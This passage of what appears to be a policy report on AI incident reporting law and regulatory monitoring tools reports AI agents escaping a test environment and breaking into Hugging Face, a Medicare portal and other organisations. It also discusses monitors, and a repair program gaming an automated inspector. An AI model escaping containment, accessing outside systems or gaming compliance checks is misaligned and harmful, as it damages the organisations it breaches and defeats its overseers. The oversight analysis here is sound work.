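The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act apply to systems built for particular purposes, while Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), US federal law does not clearly require developers to report cases in which an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers. The US duties therefore come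 mostly from state laws.

| Rule | What developers report | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents and the measures taken in response | Without undue delay | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | In use |
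| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | In force from the start of 2027 |

The definitions matter more than the deadlines. California's law covers deaths and injuries that result when someone steals or tampers with a model or when its developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that hacks a company and hurts nobody will usually fall outside all three categories. Fischer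 and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met any of these definitions, and the New York and Illinois laws will not change that.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful models got extra questions under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could be valuable, since the companies that build on a model are often the first to notice when it changes.

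### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and told the AI Office. It also published a technical report and allowed METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

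California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. This fits the wording of the law, since the breach did not kill or injure anyone.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that the Act may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta consider this case unclear, because the hack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Developers should be able to tell without a legal opinion whether they must report that their agents broke into another company.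 The simplest remedy would be to add unauthorised access to outside systems to the definition, whatever damage it causes.

A second doubt is whether supervision should wait until a system is deployed. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test. Testing and use are fairly easy to tell apart for a car or a pump, because a prototype on a closed track cannot hurt people in another country, but an AI agent under test can if it gets onto the internet. Supervision that begins when a model goes on sale would have missed this incident.

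OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Constantin describes this as an investigation and notes that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches.

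By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions from a press report. The Commission had to ask for the number of incidents, which suggests that it did not have a reliable count from the reporting duty.

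In another case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of an incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

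Even complete answers would be the companies' own account, as Cruise's reports were. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, including their test results and use of computing power. To verify accounts of incidents, a regulator would mainly need the agents' logs. It could check these against the victim's server records, which the developer does not control.

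### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

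EU law on high-risk systems already deals with this problem by allowing an incomplete first report. A developer can quickly report which system one of its agents entered and when, and say that it is still investigating what the agent did. The victim can then fix the vulnerability and save its own records before they are overwritten.

A shorter deadline would have removed only part of the delay. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) dates the breach to June and the notice to September. If OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, it must have taken at least another month to discover it. Deadlines run from discovery, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. A regulator could also require developers to review the logs of agents with internet access within a fixed period, such as a week.

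### Proposals for investigating incidents

GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies the agents had breached, and voluntary statements by developers. Its brief makes seven recommendations. Two would widen the duty to report to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Three would improve investigations by using independent investigators for serious cases, providing more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, and setting rules on which data developers must preserve. Another would give companies some legal protection to encourage early and candid reports. The last would require developers to plan their corrections, with a check that they carry them out and share the lessons.

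Tracing agents may be the most urgent of these. A company that finds an intruder in its systems usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent broke in, let alone whose agent it was. Stein and colleagues suggest that agents carry identifiers naming the responsible developer. Identifiers would help with ordinary mistakes, but an agent that has escaped from its test environment might not display its identifier, and criminals would remove it. The developer's preserved logs are therefore needed as a second way to trace an agent.

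There is also a strong case for independent investigation. GovAI finds that the voluntary investigations, including the one at Hugging Face, produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. A company that invites an investigator can decide what the investigator may see. The NTSB's transport investigations are a better model because a car company cannot turn the agency's investigators away or narrow their questions.

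Near-miss reports could overwhelm a small regulator. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and a safeguard blocks an attempt to reach a forbidden system in one of every 100,000 tasks. That would produce about 36,500 near misses a year. The reporting deadline could depend on severity, as it does under NHTSA's crash order. Developers could send monthly counts of blocked attempts and the total number of tasks, and promptly send a full report whenever an agent gets past at least one safeguard.

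Somebody also has to pay for investigations. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives, so the regulator should choose the investigator and recover the fee from the company, as with auditors. Confidentiality is a harder problem. A detailed report on how an agent broke into a system would show others how to do it again, and it may reveal trade secrets. But Stein and colleagues note that when governments have promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests have conflicted with public safety. A reasonable compromise is to send the technical details immediately to the victim and to other developers who face the same weakness, and to publish the causes and fixes once the weakness has been corrected.

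Legal protection for companies that report early could also excuse negligence. It would be safer to protect only the act of reporting, so that a prompt and complete report could not itself lead to a fine, but the company would remain liable for any damage it caused.

### Can a regulator learn a model of a chatbot?

The methods that recovered an insulin pump's rules rely on the system having few variables and modes. A language model has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 word fragments, so there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of only 20 fragments. Logs could cover only a tiny fraction of these, so learning an automaton is no more practical for a language model than for a neural network that steers from camera images.

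Agents are more promising because their actions are easier to classify than their words. An analyst could sort each step into categories, such as reading a file, running a program, contacting an approved address or contacting any other address. MELA, which learned a state machine for a detector of network attacks, works on similar records. A state machine learned from normal tasks would have no step from "running a program" to "contacting any other address", so it would reveal an escape like the one in July, but not an attack through an approved address. This is only a suggestion, because the experiments with learned automata described earlier used pumps, engines, autopilots and similar machines.

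For conversations, random sampling is more practical than a learned model. But even if a service had 100 million conversations a day and a random sample of 3,000 contained no dangerous answers, the zero-failure bound would allow for up to 100,000 dangerous answers a day. Someone would have to check 3 million conversations to show that the rate is below one in a million, and only another AI model could read that many. If that model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, people would have to sort through 30,000 false alarms.

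### CENTRY and hidden risk states

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a different kind of learned model. (This is Bonny Banerjee, not the Ayan Banerjee who worked on the artificial pancreas.) CENTRY records only the AI system's inputs and outputs, and uses them to estimate four hidden states. One changes quickly and follows the current interaction. The other three change slowly and represent the risk from the system's data, hardware and model.

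The method predicts the system's next action, measures how surprising the real action was, and updates its estimates of the hidden states. If an estimated risk is above a set limit, CENTRY changes the system's configuration. It then adjusts its own parameters and repeats the cycle.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. It normally gives cautious answers, and CENTRY assigns a probability of only 0.04 to a confident answer that cites no source and does not suggest a review. A clinician asks about taking two medicines together, and the assistant replies that no special review is needed. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability:

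−ln(0.04) ≈ 3.22.

This is above the threshold of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for further checks. It then estimates the data-risk state as a normal distribution with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.25. The data-risk rating is the probability that this state is above zero, which is 0.977, over the limit of 0.3. The ratings for hardware and model are 0.011 and 0.036, both under their limits of 0.2. CENTRY therefore turns off a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. It predicts that these changes will lower the data-risk rating to about 0.02.

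Banerjee and Raju invented all these numbers and have not yet tested CENTRY on a real system. Their example also skips the hardest step, which is working out whether the data or the model caused a surprising answer. The surprise alone does not show this, so the example assumes that earlier training on cases with known causes produced the figure of 0.977. Few such cases exist, although independent incident investigations could supply more.

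The paper proves many theorems about CENTRY, but under strong conditions. One gives a limit on the probability of blaming the wrong hidden state:

7 · exp(−IΔ²/8),

where Δ is the size of the change in the state that is really at fault and I is the amount of information that the observations carry about it. To guarantee the right answer 95% of the time, the change has to be about 6.3 times the standard error of the observations. The theorem also assumes that only one state has changed and that each state affects the system's behaviour in its own distinct way. Bad data and a bad model can easily produce the same wrong answer, so the last assumption will often fail. Another theorem shows that excess risk ratings eventually disappear, but it assumes that the excess is expected to shrink by a fixed share at every step, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

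Surprise is a poor warning signal by itself, as Banerjee and Raju acknowledge. A surprising answer may be harmless, and if a system regularly gives bad advice, a monitor that has learned this pattern will not rate the advice as surprising. The threshold in the example would also flag 4% of normal answers, or 40,000 per million.

CENTRY seems better suited to a hospital or a developer than to a regulator, because using it requires permission to reconfigure the running system. A regulator without that power could still use the estimates, for instance to decide which component to ask about first. The paper does not report any regulator doing this.

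### An automated Inspector and Mechanic

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes dividing compliance work between two programs, because AI systems change faster than human experts can check them. The Inspector checks whether the current system complies with the law. If it does not, the Inspector reports the problem to the Mechanic, which repairs the system and sends it back for inspection until it passes. If the two programs get stuck in a loop, a supervising program can pause the system.

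For example, the Inspector might find that a training dataset contains too many errors to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It would name the dataset and the provision, and the Mechanic would correct the data and retrain the model. If the Inspector reported only that the system was non-compliant, the Mechanic would have to repeat the inspection to find the fault.

Marino and Lane suggest that a regulator or an auditor could run the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic. This would give the regulator its own check without requiring the developer to reveal everything about the system. The arrangement resembles the certification game for medical devices and shares its weakness, because an Inspector with less access gives vaguer diagnoses and can miss violations in the parts it cannot examine. The Inspector also needs proof that the information it receives is true, and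 Marino and Lane list verifying data remotely as an unsolved problem.

A Mechanic with unlimited attempts will tend to find changes that satisfy the Inspector, whether or not they make the system safer. Volkswagen's engineers found such changes by hand to pass emissions tests. The regulator should therefore keep some of its tests secret, change them often and limit the Mechanic's attempts.

Automatic repairs also make it harder to build up field evidence. Marino and Lane want the Mechanic's changes to go live without human testing, so that violations end quickly. But each repair produces a new version with no field record. If an Inspector runs every hour and wrongly finds a violation 1% of the time, it will trigger about 88 unnecessary repairs a year. It would be safer to let the Mechanic make reversible changes by itself, such as switching off a tool, but hold back retrained models for review.

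Marino and Lane propose a design, but do not report a working system or any use by a regulator. They describe, but have not built, a benchmark of complete AI systems that experts would label as compliant or not. They accept that experts may disagree about the labels, since many legal requirements have no agreed measure.

A small experiment suggests that automated inspection is still unreliable, at least with small models. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small language models judge 49 prompt-answer pairs against checklists based on legal and accessibility rules. They agreed with the reference labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, while guessing would score 50% if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert chose models small enough to run on a laptop so that private data would not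 have to leave the organisation. Larger models would probably do better.

Dussert also proposes sending a case to a human whenever the automated judges disagree. That would catch some errors, but not those that all the judges share, so a regulator would still need people to check a random sample of the cases where the judges agree. A first Inspector could avoid much of the difficulty by checking only rules that need no legal judgement, such as a ban on an agent contacting addresses outside its approved list.
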